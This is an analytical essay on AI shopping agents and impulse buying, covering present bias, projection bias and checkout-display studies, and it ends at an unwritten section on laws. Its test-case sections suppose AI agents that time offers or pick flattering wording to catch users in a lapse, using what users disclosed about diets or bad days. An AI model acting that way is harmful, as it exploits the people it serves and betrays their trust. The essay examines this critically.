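# AI Shopping Agents at the Moment of Decision and the Exploitation of Impulse

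## Impulse purchases, the moment of decision and the AI agents now present at it

An AI shopping agent is a program that recommends products to people, sells to them or buys things on their behalf, usually through ordinary conversation. Retailers, chatbot companies and social media firms now run these agents. They are present in the last minutes or seconds before somebody pays, a moment shops have long valued. Supermarkets put chocolate beside the till because people standing there buy things they never meant to, and online shops put countdown timers and pre-ticked extras at checkout. An agent can also talk, fit its wording to the shopper and choose when to mention a product.

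The worry is that companies will use AI agents to profit from impulse by reaching people when they will agree to a purchase they would have turned down earlier that day. Many people enjoy an impulse purchase and never regret it, so selling to an impulse is not always exploitative, and we need a separate test to tell when it is. We first need to define an impulse purchase.

### Unplanned, impulse and compulsive buying

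An unplanned purchase is one the buyer had not decided on before the shopping trip or session began, whatever the reason for it. It can be sensible, as when someone walks past the washing-up liquid and remembers that the bottle at home is empty. An impulse purchase is an unplanned purchase made on a sudden urge with little deliberation.

Early consumer research treated the two as more or less the same thing. Hawkins Stern, writing in the *Journal of Marketing* in 1962, went some way towards separating them. The article grew out of a study that Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, had commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute, because Wrigley wanted to know where the market for "impulse items" was heading. Stern described four patterns:

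- **Pure impulse buying** is a purchase for novelty or escape that breaks the buyer's normal pattern.
- **Reminder impulse buying** happens when the shopper sees an item and remembers needing it.
- **Suggestion impulse buying** happens when the shopper sees an item for the first time and recognises a use for it.
- **Planned impulse buying** is shopping for price discounts, with the choice of items left to whatever is on offer.

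All four kinds are unplanned in the sense above, but only the pure kind is clearly an impulse purchase. The suggestion kind may or may not be one. A company selling gum had little reason to care about the difference, since a reminded customer and an impulsive one pay the same price.

Dennis Rook's *The Buying Impulse* (1987) redefined impulse buying by the shopper's state of mind rather than by whether the purchase was planned. It occurs when a consumer feels a "sudden, often powerful and persistent urge to buy something immediately". The urge may cause emotional conflict and tends to come with less regard for consequences. Rook's exploratory study examined how these episodes feel when they begin, how people cope with the urge, which they sometimes resist, and what harm follows when they give in. The consumer researchers Kacen and Lee similarly describe highly impulsive buyers as people who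 reflect little, feel drawn to the object and want immediate gratification.

Estimates of impulse buying depend heavily on how it is defined. *Impulse buying*, a review by Iyer, Blut and colleagues (2019) that pools 231 samples and more than 75,000 consumers, repeats an estimate that people make about 62% of in-store purchases impulsively. That is believable if it counts all unplanned purchases, including items that shoppers remember they need when they see them. It is not believable as a count of purchases driven by sudden and powerful urges, because such urges would then have to account for much of a weekly grocery shop. Large figures for "impulse buying" probably mostly measure unplanned buying.

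Rook and Fisher (1995), in *Normative Influences on Impulsive Buying Behavior*, found that the trait of buying impulsiveness predicted what people bought only when they thought that acting on impulse was appropriate. *Revisiting Normative Influences on Impulsive Buying Behavior* (2006) confirmed the pattern with a general consumer sample in South Korea. A seller can therefore raise impulse sales either by strengthening the urge or by weakening the buyer's feeling that giving in would be wrong. A chocolate bar on a shelf mostly strengthens the urge. A salesperson or a conversational program can also weaken that feeling, by remarking that the customer has earned a treat.

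Compulsive buying is a repeated pattern that disrupts a person's life. Compulsive buyers describe shopping sprees in which they felt out of control and bought things they did not need and sometimes could not use. Many say they shopped in response to something else that had gone wrong. The boundary between compulsive and impulse buying is not sharp, since very frequent impulse buying can also be an escape from low mood. But most impulse buyers are not compulsive, and evidence about one group does not automatically apply to the other.

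### Why a choice in the moment can differ from one made the day before

Economists use a simple model called present bias to explain why people buy things they had earlier meant not to buy. In this model, people give extra weight to what they feel now over everything that comes later, so a choice made in the moment can differ from one made in advance.

Suppose a $40 item gives the buyer $30 worth of enjoyment as soon as they have it, but buying it means going without $40 of other things in the following weeks. The buyer in this example counts anything felt now at full value and anything felt later at 0.7 of its value.

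| When the buyer decides | Enjoyment counts as | Cost counts as | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day earlier | 0.7 × $30 = $21 | 0.7 × $40 = $28 | Refuse |
| In the moment | $30 | 0.7 × $40 = $28 | Buy |

The item, the price and the person are the same in both rows. The cost is in the future on both days, so it counts as $28 each time. Only the enjoyment changes, from future to immediate, which raises its value from $21 to $30. An unbiased buyer would weigh $30 of enjoyment against a $40 cost and refuse on both days.

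In the model, when the buyer decides matters only for some items. A $40 item that gives less than $28 of enjoyment is not worth buying even in the moment, and one that gives more than $40 is worth buying whenever the buyer considers it. Between those values, the choice depends on when the buyer makes it, so a seller gains by controlling that timing, without improving the product or cutting the price.

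People buy on impulse online, even though this account suggests that delivery times should discourage it. If the parcel takes three days, the enjoyment is also in the future, and the comparison returns to $21 against $28. One plausible explanation is that buyers get part of the pleasure when they click. Iyer and colleagues cite older work suggesting that the arousal of buying may be a stronger motive than owning the product. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) cites psychological research in which waiting for a chosen item produced substantial happiness, sometimes more than the item itself. If this explanation is right, delivery times protect online buyers less than the simple model suggests.

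Present bias affects how much weight a person gives the future. The psychologist and economist George Loewenstein described a different mechanism, the "hot state", in which hunger, excitement or distress changes what a person wants. People in a calm state are also poor at predicting what they will want in a hot one. Suppose the snack box in the example would give a well-fed buyer only $25 of enjoyment. That buyer refuses it even at the till, because $25 is less than $28. Hunger raises the enjoyment to $30, and the same buyer takes it. The effects of the two mechanisms combine, and a seller who can tell that somebody is hungry or upset has some evidence of whether that person will buy.

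It is less clear which feelings matter most. Iyer and colleagues found that mood and self-control help explain how personality, spare money and marketing lead to impulse purchases. But some of the studies they reviewed link impulse buying to delight, while others link it to sadness, with people shopping to improve a bad mood. Another idea in that literature is that willpower runs down with use and is therefore weakest at the end of the day. When Martin Hagger and colleagues tested this idea across 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect. A claim that an AI agent could exploit tired shoppers in the evening would need stronger evidence.

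### Three choices within the moment of decision

The moment of decision is the short period in which a person chooses whether to buy, what to buy and whether to pay now. In a shop, all three choices happen within a few seconds, but they are separate and go wrong in different ways.

The confusion over "unplanned" purchases comes partly from mixing up the decision to buy with the choice of product. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported on research by Bell and colleagues, who complained that earlier studies had never made clear whether the term meant switching to a different brand of detergent or buying from a category that was not on the shopping list. Shoppers who switch brands had already decided to buy detergent, while those who buy from an unlisted category have changed their minds about whether to buy.

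An AI shopping agent can influence whether a person buys something, which product they choose and whether they pay immediately. It can talk someone who wants headphones into buying a speaker as well, so that they spend money they would otherwise have kept. It can put a sponsored option (a product whose seller pays for promotion) at the top of the list, and the buyer may get worse headphones or pay more for them. It can also say that the discount ends in ten minutes, which pressures the buyer to pay before they have had time to think it over.

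Impulse matters most in deciding whether to buy and whether to pay now. Steering means shifting a buyer towards an option because it serves the seller or a sponsor. It can harm even a calm buyer, who may choose the wrong headphones because they trusted a biased ranking. Evidence that an agent steers people between brands is therefore not enough to show that it exploits impulse.

The cost in the example counts as only $28 because the buyer feels it later. A buyer who felt the full $40 at the moment of payment would compare it with $30 and stop. Saved cards and instalment plans plausibly delay that feeling. They also remove friction, meaning any time, effort or extra step between wanting something and having paid for it. Friction is annoying, and shops have good reasons to reduce it, but it also gives the moment of temptation time to pass.

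### What a language model is, and who instructs it

These agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train the models further to answer questions and follow instructions. The trained models can discuss nearly any product with nearly anyone, and can do so differently each time.

An agent is a language model with the means to act. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, uses email to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot helps to draft a message, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a suitable reply and send it. Conventional software can also carry out a job, but somebody has to spell out the steps. The language model lets an agent work out the steps itself.

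A company that puts a model in front of customers gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary prose that the user normally never sees. A retailer might use it to set the assistant's name and tone, and to tell the assistant to bring up the extended warranty whenever a customer is about to pay. The customer then reads a friendly remark about warranties, with no sign that it came from the retailer's instructions. The retailer can change the sales tactic by rewriting a sentence, without redesigning a page, and an outsider looking at the shop's website would see no difference.

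### Whom the agent works for

The same model can therefore serve quite different masters, and the agents now on the market fall into three roles.

A **retailer's assistant** answers questions inside a shop's own site or app. Kate Spade New York, the fashion brand, introduced one in 2026 that uses Amazon's Alexa technology, which Amazon now supplies to other retailers, according to Chain Store Age. Most customers probably understand that a shop's assistant wants to sell them something, and the companies behind these tools are open about that aim with their business clients. Bartholomew notes that Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell", and that Mastercard credits its assistant, Shopping Muse, with turning 15% to 20% more browsers into buyers than ordinary search does. That figure comes from the company selling the assistant, and it does not separate customers who found what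 they wanted from customers who bought something they did not want. People who choose to chat with an assistant may also have been closer to buying anyway.

A **general chatbot that carries advertising** is the least familiar of the three. The leading example is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which began showing advertisements to some users in 2026. People bring these chatbots their homework, health worries and family arguments. They may be less wary than they would be in a shop, and may already have revealed that they are anxious or celebrating. In *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*, Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, observes that language models can now help a person to research a product and complete the purchase in one conversation. Previously, having to leave an article, find the shop and type in a card number slowed the purchase. The retailer's assistant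 counts as a *seller's agent*, and so does this kind of chatbot when an advertiser pays for what it shows.

The remaining role is the *buyer's agent*, which searches, chooses or pays on the buyer's behalf. A current example is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill in forms, negotiate and check out through a payment service that generates a single-use card number. It asks the person before each purchase. A second program on the same machine, called the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, but Meta presents this as a security measure, not a check on whether a purchase is a good idea. Meta also states that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems. This promise matters because Meta's main business is advertising, and Constantin (2026) mentions it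 near the start of *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reports that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend for them. The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026) reports that Muse nevertheless had 5.2 million daily users by the end of November. In the same few days, Meta brought Muse to Britain and OpenAI released a rival there, called Dots. The daily total does not show how many Muse users let the agent buy anything.

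A buyer's agent can suggest purchases as well as carry out decisions its user has already made. Nick Baughan, a Meta executive whom The Media Leader quotes, seems to have already settled on a jumper when he used Muse to find "a very specific jumper at a very reasonable discount". But Muse also makes suggestions unprompted. In Meta's own example, it turns a recipe video that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, though the user had not asked to buy groceries. Muse suggests the purchase and picks the items before it asks for approval, which leaves the user mainly to decide whether to pay now.

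## When selling to an impulse is exploitation

When Muse turns a saved recipe video into a grocery list, it suggests a purchase that its user had not planned, and the user may be glad of it. A suggestion like that amounts to exploiting an impulse only if five things are true:

1. At some moments people choose against their own earlier and later judgement.
2. A seller can recognise those moments or create them.
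3. The seller times or words the offer for that reason.
4. The buyer ends up worse off by their own judgement.
5. The buyer could not easily notice what was happening, or could not easily avoid it.

If any one of these fails, the sale may still be pushy, dishonest or overpriced, but the complaint is then a different one.

Much of this thinking comes from American legal scholarship. In 1999 Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the name "market manipulation" for companies profiting from predictable mistakes, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, calls this "nudging for profit" and argues that personal data lets companies find the weak points of a particular customer at a given time. Calo imagines someone trying not to snack between meals who gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop when they are least likely to resist. Shops have always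 put doughnuts where people can see them, so the difficulty is explaining why the text is worse.

### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of influence that people often confuse. The table gives its definitions of the first four and adds exploitation of impulse for comparison.

| Kind of influence | What the influencer does | Must it be hidden? | Must the person end up worse off? |
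|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Openly offers reasons or incentives that the person can weigh | No | No |
| Nudging | Arranges the setting of a choice so that people predictably choose differently, without removing options or changing the incentives much | No | No |
| Deception | Causes a false belief | The truth must be | No |
| Manipulation | Covertly influences how the person decides | Yes | No |
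| Exploitation of impulse | Uses a passing state to make a sale that the buyer's steadier judgement rejects | No | Yes |

Deception, manipulation and exploitation can overlap. An agent that invents a shortage to hurry an excited customer deceives and manipulates them, and it may also have exploited them if they regret the purchase. Susser and colleagues argue that a nudge becomes manipulative when it is hidden and works through a weakness in the person's judgement.

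Manipulation is the closest of these to exploitation, but two of their examples show how it differs. In the first, someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink goes out with friends, who parade the finest martinis in front of them. The friends have not manipulated anyone, because the drinker can see exactly what they are doing. In the second, other friends know that the same person worries about gaining weight, and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will come across them. The person decides not to drink and agrees that this is the better choice. These friends have manipulated the person because their influence was hidden, even though it did no harm to the person's health or finances.

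Exploitation requires a loss, but it can be done openly. Susser and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which an employee competing for a promotion openly tries to make a rival, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. They deny that this is manipulation. If the rival could not resist, they count it as coercion, and if the rival could, then the rival simply acted on bad reasons. That may be the right way to use the word, although other philosophers disagree. But the employee still used a known weakness for their own gain, and a definition of exploitation that required concealment would exclude a seller who did the same.

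### Is the choice in the moment a mistake?

Many economists would start from revealed preference, the idea that people show what they want by what they choose. Somebody who refuses a cake at noon and buys it at nine that night has shown two preferences, and it is not obvious why the earlier one should override the later. Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, describes the switch but doesn't settle which preference should take priority.

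It helps to consider a third judgement, made after the purchase. If the same person wishes at breakfast that they had left the cake alone, two of their three judgements agree, and the one made in front of the cake differs. A change of mind alone doesn't count against a purchase. Someone who always refuses olives, tries one at a party and likes them ever after has learned something, and their later judgement supports the purchase. Returning goods is also a choice, and one that takes some trouble, so an economist who trusts choices has to count it.

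Researchers can use weather to look for such mistakes, because a cold morning changes how people feel without changing much about what they will need next year. *Projection bias* is the tendency to know which way one's tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, gives the example of a coat. Everybody knows that a coat is worth more to a cold person than to a warm one, but someone with projection bias who is cold now will overestimate how much they will want the coat on an ordinary day.

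Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, looked for that mistake in catalogue orders of cold-weather items. They tested whether customers were more likely to return items ordered on colder days. They estimate that a 30°F drop in temperature on the order date raises the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. If customers normally returned 200 of every 1,000 orders, that increase would bring the number to about 208. Customers also return coats because of poor fit or broken zips, but those returns should not depend on the temperature when the customer ordered.

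That is a small effect for a very large swing in temperature. Returns probably understate regret, since some people keep coats they don't want. But a cold snap might attract hesitant shoppers who return more of everything they buy.

Studies of this type may also fail to remove the effect of the season. Joe and Uri (2016), in *Controlling the Weather*, gathered ten articles that use weather to predict behaviour. Such studies usually control for the season by comparing days within the same month, or occasionally the same week. But temperatures also shift with the season within a month, and the average in Philadelphia climbs from 39°F on 1 March to 50°F on 31 March. Joe and Uri used the temperature in Philadelphia to "predict" the length of the day in Bangkok. This spurious relationship persisted under both monthly and weekly controls, and disappeared when they added the historical average temperature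 for each calendar date. Christmas could similarly bias catalogue data, because gift-buying picks up as December gets colder, and gifts may be returned more often. Joe and Uri report no re-analysis of the catalogue orders with the stricter control, so the 3.95 percent figure deserves some caution.

Meghan Busse and co-authors published the evidence from car sales in 2015. An earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, covers more than forty million vehicle transactions and four million house purchases. Whether people chose a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car depended heavily on the weather at the time, in a way that standard economic theory does not explain. A swimming pool also added more to the value of a house in summer than in winter. Devin Pope, one of the co-authors, repeated the convertible analysis with the control that Joe and Uri recommend, and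 the finding held.

A car lasts for years, and one sunny afternoon is a poor predictor of how many more will follow. So a passing state can affect even a large and presumably well-considered purchase. But the sales figures do not show that people came to regret their convertibles. We have to rely on the catalogue returns for evidence that buyers undo such purchases, and that evidence is more direct but less reliable.

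### Recognising the moment or creating it

Catalogue companies don't control the temperature. To exploit a lapse, a seller has to know that it is happening or cause it. A sceptic might doubt that this is new, because salespeople have always sized up their customers.

Calo accepts that sellers exploited customers' impulses before digital marketing, but thinks their reach was limited. A salesperson can guess a budget from the customer's watch and may even spot a weakness, but knows little beyond what the customer reveals in person, and cannot redesign the shop for each visitor. Mass advertising reached everybody but had to treat them much alike. Calo considers the combination of personal tailoring and mass reach new, and calls it the "systemization of the personal".

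Calo describes how a company could do this without a psychological theory, by working backwards from its own records. It would establish what a customer typically does, identify the departures that made it money, and watch for the same circumstances to return. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the company could use that fact without knowing why.

This helps Calo's argument, part of which relies on the doubtful idea that willpower runs down with use. He supposed that a company might count the decisions someone made in a day and approach them when their willpower was lowest. A company working from sales records would not need that idea to be true. It might act on some coincidental patterns, but it would soon notice which patterns kept producing sales.

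An advertisement's wording can help create the impulse to buy. Calo reports research by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues on "persuasion profiling", in which a program learns what kind of appeal works on a particular person. It would describe a toothpaste as "best selling" to someone who follows the crowd, and add "while supplies last" for someone who reacts to scarcity. The second customer may have felt no hurry until the advertisement mentioned supplies.

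### Timing an offer to catch a lapse

Good timing alone doesn't make a sale exploitative. Every competent seller times offers for when people are likely to buy, so most retail would otherwise count as exploitation. Ice-cream vans, for example, go out on hot days, and nobody thinks worse of them for it.

We can separate the cases by asking whether the seller would still choose this time and this wording if the buyer were certain to judge the purchase the same way tomorrow. The ice-cream van would, because people want ice cream when they are hot, eat it within minutes and are still content that evening. The doughnut shop would have no reason to wait until its customer's resolve fails, because a customer whose judgement held steady would give the same answer at any time of day.

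Calo proposes a related limit, that regulators should step in only where the interests of the company and the customer clearly diverge. A hotel chain that remembers a guest's need for a hypoallergenic pillow is using personal data for the guest's benefit, as is a website that changes its layout for people with poor eyesight. Neither gains from customers choosing differently than they would on reflection.

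The reason behind an offer is harder to find when no person chose its timing. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be intentional, but a program that adjusts itself to increase sales could end up sending messages late in the evening without any employee deciding that it should. The reason then lies in how the program selects its tactics. It keeps the late messages because they sell, and they sell because people's judgement lapses at that hour. Once the company learns this and leaves the program running, it has adopted the reason as its own. Until then, it may be fairer to call the company careless than exploitative.

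### Worse off, by whose judgement?

Unplanned buying is often fun. If we count only the money and calories, every treat looks like a loss, because we leave out the pleasure that led the person to buy it. A definition of exploitation that left out this pleasure would wrongly include the sale of most birthday presents people buy for themselves.

But the buyer's later judgement includes the pleasure. If somebody spends $40 on a whim and thinks a week later that it was worth it, they are no worse off, whatever they had resolved beforehand. Calo also accepts that an impulse purchase or an emotional pitch need not threaten anyone's autonomy in a deep sense. He finds it harder to say what harm there is in getting someone to buy an extra bottle of water, which is not bad for them. On the definition used here, whether there is harm depends on what the buyer thinks of the purchase afterwards, and most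 people will not think about a bottle of water again.

This raises the charge of paternalism, because whoever decides which purchases left people worse off may simply dislike how others spend their money. Calo runs into this problem when he considers modelling each consumer's rational choice, which he concedes is probably infeasible because what is rational for one person may not be for another. A young investor, for instance, can tolerate risks that an older one should avoid.

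Buyers can supply the standard themselves, though. People set budgets, cancel orders, return goods and can say whether they would buy the same thing again. This evidence is imperfect, because some people feel guilty about things they thoroughly enjoyed and others talk themselves into liking what they are stuck with. A better survey can reduce these errors in measuring the buyer's opinion, but no survey could turn an outsider's view of what people ought to want into their own view. The main objection to paternalism is also that it takes options away, and a seller who stops timing offers to catch buyers in a lapse still leaves them free to buy the same things.

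In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) accept that covert influence can cost people money, but argue that the damage to autonomy is a deeper harm. In *Online Manipulation* they quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. On this view, covert influence wrongs the buyer even when the purchase turns out well. That seems a good reason to object to manipulation separately from exploitation. The definition of exploitation still requires a loss, since to exploit someone in this sense is to gain at their expense.

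### What the buyer could have done

Adults know that shops want to sell them things. They can walk past the chocolate, mute the notifications or delete the app, and if they give in to a temptation they could see, the choice is theirs. The first martini example supports this view.

But buyers can guard only against influence they can see or escape. Calo compares online offers with door-to-door selling, for which American regulators introduced a cooling-off period in 1972. A person who answers the door has had no chance to start thinking critically before the pitch begins, and may find it hard to end the conversation without being rude. A phone that delivers offers at any hour also catches people unprepared. A friendly agent in mid-conversation might make it hard to leave politely as well, although closing a program is much easier than turning away a person at the door.

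Knowing one's own weaknesses helps less than it should. If people underestimate how much hunger or cold will affect them, someone can know about a weakness and still prepare for a milder version of it. Two people can also share blame, so someone who takes a wallet left on a bar is still a thief even though its owner was careless.

The buyer's responsibility does rule out some accusations of exploitation. Chocolate beside the till is familiar and in the same place for everyone. Shoppers can see both the temptation and the reason for it, and most can avoid it with little effort. The best explanation of why the doughnut text is worse is that it arrives uninvited, at a time somebody chose for this one recipient, who can see the offer but not why it came then.

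### Four test cases

A man sells umbrellas outside a station whenever it rains, to people who had not planned to buy one. He times his offer to their state, but he isn't exploiting a lapse in judgment, because they need to stay dry and most will still think so the next day. If he doubles the price in a downpour, they may resent it, much as Calo's flower buyer would resent paying more because the seller knew she had just quarrelled with her spouse. Both buyers still wanted what they bought, so their complaint is about the price. The umbrella seller comes closer to exploitation if he stocks a $90 model and relies on wet people to overestimate how much they will want it in June, though they can still see the rain and the seller, and can walk away.

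The definition of exploitation applies equally to human and AI sellers. Suppose a salesperson and an AI agent each tell a hesitant customer that she has earned the shoes. If they know only that she likes the shoes, both are probably innocent. But suppose the agent chose that sentence because the customer had told it about a humiliating day at work, and its records show that people buy more after such disclosures and often return what they bought. The customer can see the compliment but not how the agent selected it. A salesperson who used such a disclosure in the same way would deserve the same blame. Salespeople seldom hear so much, however, and can work on only a few customers at a time, so the AI could do far more damage in total even though each sale is no worse.

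**Dessert for a user on a diet.** A user tells a meal-ordering agent that they are avoiding sugar, and the agent offers cheesecake with dinner. The user's earlier judgement is unusually clear because they stated it. If the agent shows the same cheesecake to everyone, ignoring the diet is a fault but not exploitation. It would be exploitation if the agent offered the cheesecake tonight because this user tends to give in after a bad day, and the user wished the next morning that it hadn't. The offer is open, as the martinis were, so Susser and colleagues might not call it manipulation unless the agent concealed its reason for offering the cheesecake then. The user also disclosed the diet to get help with it, and is likely to be less guarded with the agent than with a waiter. If it was the user's birthday and they enjoyed the cheesecake, the agent did them no harm.

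**An offer held back until late at night.** Suppose an agent has a discount ready at noon but holds it until 11:30 p.m. The delay may be innocent, since the user may work all day or have asked for evening messages. But the seller's records may suggest that customers accept offers at night that they would refuse during the day, and return more of what they buy then. A seller who delays the discount for that reason is timing it to catch a lapse in judgment, and the customer cannot tell that the same discount existed at noon. Susser and colleagues make a similar distinction about the messages Uber sends to keep its drivers on the road. They do not consider the ordinary messages manipulative, but would worry if Uber secretly timed them to when a driver had bills to pay. The late discount exploits the customers who buy and regret it. If the seller has misread its records and night-time buyers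 are as satisfied as anyone else, the seller has only attempted to exploit them.

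## What selling at the point of purchase does to what people buy

A seller who holds a discount back until 11:30 p.m. expects the timing to change what people buy. Supermarkets expect location to do the same. Food manufacturers pay them for space at the checkout, according to *The retail food environment following a mandatory healthy checkout policy* (2026). Some chains have removed sweets from their checkouts, either by choice or because a law required it. Their sales afterwards are the best evidence of how much the location mattered.

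### How much buying is unplanned

The highest estimates come from POPAI, a trade association for in-store advertising and displays. Its *2012 Shopper Engagement Study* (2012) put the "in-store decision rate" in American supermarkets at 76%, and POPAI (2014) reported 82% for mass merchants, the big general stores. *From Point of Purchase to Path to Purchase* (Bell, Corsten and Knox, 2011) found far less unplanned buying. Across 3,014 supermarket trips by 441 households, people bought from an average of 5.0 product categories they had planned and 1.4 they had not, so about 22% of the categories were unplanned.

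Most of the gap comes from what each side counts and when it asks. This invented basket shows how each method would classify the same five items.

| Item | What the shopper had in mind | POPAI's method | Bell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Named the brand at the door and bought it | Planned | Planned |
| Bread | Wanted bread, no brand in mind | Decided in store | Planned |
| Detergent | Named one brand, bought another | Decided in store | Planned |
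| Toothpaste | Meant to buy it, forgot to mention it at the door | Decided in store | Planned |
| Chocolate | Had not thought of it | Decided in store | Unplanned |

POPAI's method gives 80% for this basket and the other method gives 20%, though the shopper made only one unplanned purchase in the ordinary sense.

The bread and detergent rows depend on how the terms are defined. POPAI's 76% combines unplanned purchases (55%), purchases where the shopper had planned the category but not the brand (15%), and brand switches (6%). That total was a record in 2012, even though unplanned purchases had fallen from 60% in 1995 to 55%.

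That still leaves a gap between 55% and 22%, and the toothpaste row suggests one reason. POPAI's interviewers asked 2,400 shoppers at the entrance what they planned to buy and compared the answers with their till receipts, so anything a shopper forgot to mention counted as unplanned. Bell and colleagues had households record after each trip whether they had planned each category or decided on it in the store. That avoids the problem of forgetting, but people may persuade themselves afterwards that they had planned something they chose in the store. The first method probably overstates unplanned buying, and the second probably understates it.

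The trips also differed. POPAI interviewed people on stock-up or top-up trips to large, busy American stores. Bell and colleagues studied Dutch households that often walked or cycled to the shop and made many small trips, and the unplanned share of purchases tends to rise with the size of the basket. Bell and colleagues also used broad categories. "Cake, biscuits, chocolate, sweets" was a single category, so their measure could miss unplanned purchases at the checkout, such as a chocolate bar picked up by someone who had planned to buy biscuits.

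POPAI's members have an interest in a high figure, but this explains little of the difference. Two academics, Kollat and Willett, used the same kind of entrance interview in the 1960s and classed 50.5% of purchases as unplanned.

Much of this buying is the reminder kind that Stern described, not impulse. When POPAI asked people why they had bought something unplanned, the most common answer was that they had remembered in the store that they needed or wanted it. The second most common was that it was on sale. Many shoppers also expect to buy things they have not yet thought of. Stilley, Inman and Wakefield studied more than 300 grocery shoppers and describe the "slack" that people leave in their mental budgets for these purchases. Someone who sets out with $60 to spend and $50 worth of items in mind can buy $10 of unplanned food without overspending.

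Knowledge at Wharton reports, from a related paper by the same researchers, that people bought nothing unplanned on just over 60% of trips and averaged three unplanned purchases on the rest. Bell concluded that the kind of shopper matters more than the store. But the 2011 article compared trips by the same household and found that people bought more unplanned items when they noticed special offers, especially offers on a separate display. The effect was smaller than when the researchers compared different households, which suggests that earlier studies had overstated it. People may also remember a display better if they bought something from it.

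### From noticing a product to buying it

Inman, Ferraro and Winer (2004), in *Where the Rubber Meets the Road*, an early version of work they published in 2009, divide the process by which a display leads to a purchase into four stages. The shopper comes across the product, is willing to pay attention to it, recognises a need for it and buys it. They tested this model on POPAI interviews with about 4,200 shoppers in 14 American cities.

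How much of the store people saw had the biggest effect on how many decisions they made there. They made many more on major shopping trips and when they walked down every aisle. In-store decisions were also more common for products displayed at the checkout or the end of an aisle than for those within the aisle. People with and without a shopping list were equally likely to make unplanned purchases. The list mainly affected whether they had chosen a brand in advance.

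Inman and colleagues also cite an older experiment on four products that separates the effect of location from that of visibility. Giving a brand more space on its usual shelf raised its sales by 19% to 39%, while displaying it in a second place raised them by 77% to 243%. These are sales of one brand, and some of the buyers would otherwise have bought a competing brand or bought the same one a week later.

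*Deconstructing the "First Moment of Truth"* (Hui, Huang and colleagues, 2013) used video to track grocery shoppers as they shopped. The researchers asked people at the entrance what they intended to buy, then watched which other products they considered and which of those they bought. The video captured products that people picked up and put back, which till receipts don't show.

Whether shoppers considered an unplanned item and whether they bought it depended on different things. According to *New Study Reveals Secrets to Increasing Unplanned Purchases*, NYU Stern's summary of the research, shoppers were more likely to consider an unplanned item if it was on promotion, needed refrigeration or was a treat such as chocolate. Once they were considering it, the promotion made no significant difference to whether they bought it. They were more likely to buy if they stood close to the shelf,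 still had room in their mental budget or talked to a member of staff.

The finding about staff is relevant to AI sales assistants because it suggests that a conversation may matter at the stage where a price cut no longer does. It is only a correlation, though, and people who stop to ask about a product or step closer to the shelf are probably already more interested in it. To learn how location affects what people buy, researchers need cases where someone has changed it.

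### Taking sweets away from the checkout

In *Supermarket policies on less-healthy food at checkouts*, Ejlerskov, Sharp and colleagues (2018) studied nine British chains that together held more than 90% of the country's grocery market. Six introduced a policy on checkout food between 2013 and 2017, and the three that made no change served as comparisons.

The researchers used records from about 30,000 households that scanned all the food they brought home. They counted small packs of sweets, chocolate and crisps, the sizes that shops usually put beside the till. For each of the six chains, they extended the sales trend from the year before the policy and adjusted it for seasonal peaks such as Easter. For all but one, they also used comparison chains to allow for changes across the market. They compared actual sales with these projections.

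In the first four weeks, sales were 17.3% below the projection on average. After a year they were still 15.5% below it.

The first figure is more reliable than the second. When the researchers used the average of all three comparison chains instead of the best match for each chain, the early fall remained, but the fall after a year was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Of the six chains, three had a clear immediate drop and only two had a clear drop after a year. Some policies were vague, such as limiting confectionery to one checkout in three.

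The same researchers report a much larger difference for food that people ate before they got home. In a separate panel of about 7,500 people, chains with a checkout policy sold 76% fewer of these snacks than those without one, after allowing for market share. There are good reasons not to treat this figure as the size of the impulse effect, even though a chocolate bar eaten on the way to the car is more likely to be an impulse purchase than one put away in a cupboard.

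The panel began only in 2015, so the researchers could not compare sales before and after the policies. The group without a policy consisted of just one supermarket chain and the convenience stores of another. In 2016 those convenience stores sold about 42 million packs for each percentage point of grocery market share, compared with about 15 million at the chain without a policy and between 3 and 10 million at the stores with a policy. People go to convenience stores for a snack to eat straight away, regardless of what is beside the till.

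*Voluntary policies on checkout foods and healthfulness of foods displayed*, a survey of 33 supermarkets in one English city in 2017, adds to the doubt. Less-healthy products made up 72% of checkout food in stores with no policy, 75% in stores with a vague policy and 52% in stores with a clear one. Yet chains with vague policies had almost as large a gap in on-the-go sales as chains with clear ones. If vague policies barely changed the mix of food at the checkout, they can hardly have removed three-quarters of the snack purchases, so the 17% fall is a better guide to the effect of location.

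Adding healthier snacks without removing the sweets seems to do much less. *Can unhealthy food purchases at checkout counters be discouraged* describes an experiment in deprived urban areas of the Netherlands, in which a supermarket chain put displays of healthier snacks at the checkouts of 15 stores and left 9 others as they were. Sales of unhealthy checkout snacks did not change significantly compared with the other stores. They were also low to begin with, at fewer than two per 100 customers. A display that few customers buy from can still be worth having for a shop that serves thousands a day.

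### Laws on where shops may put food

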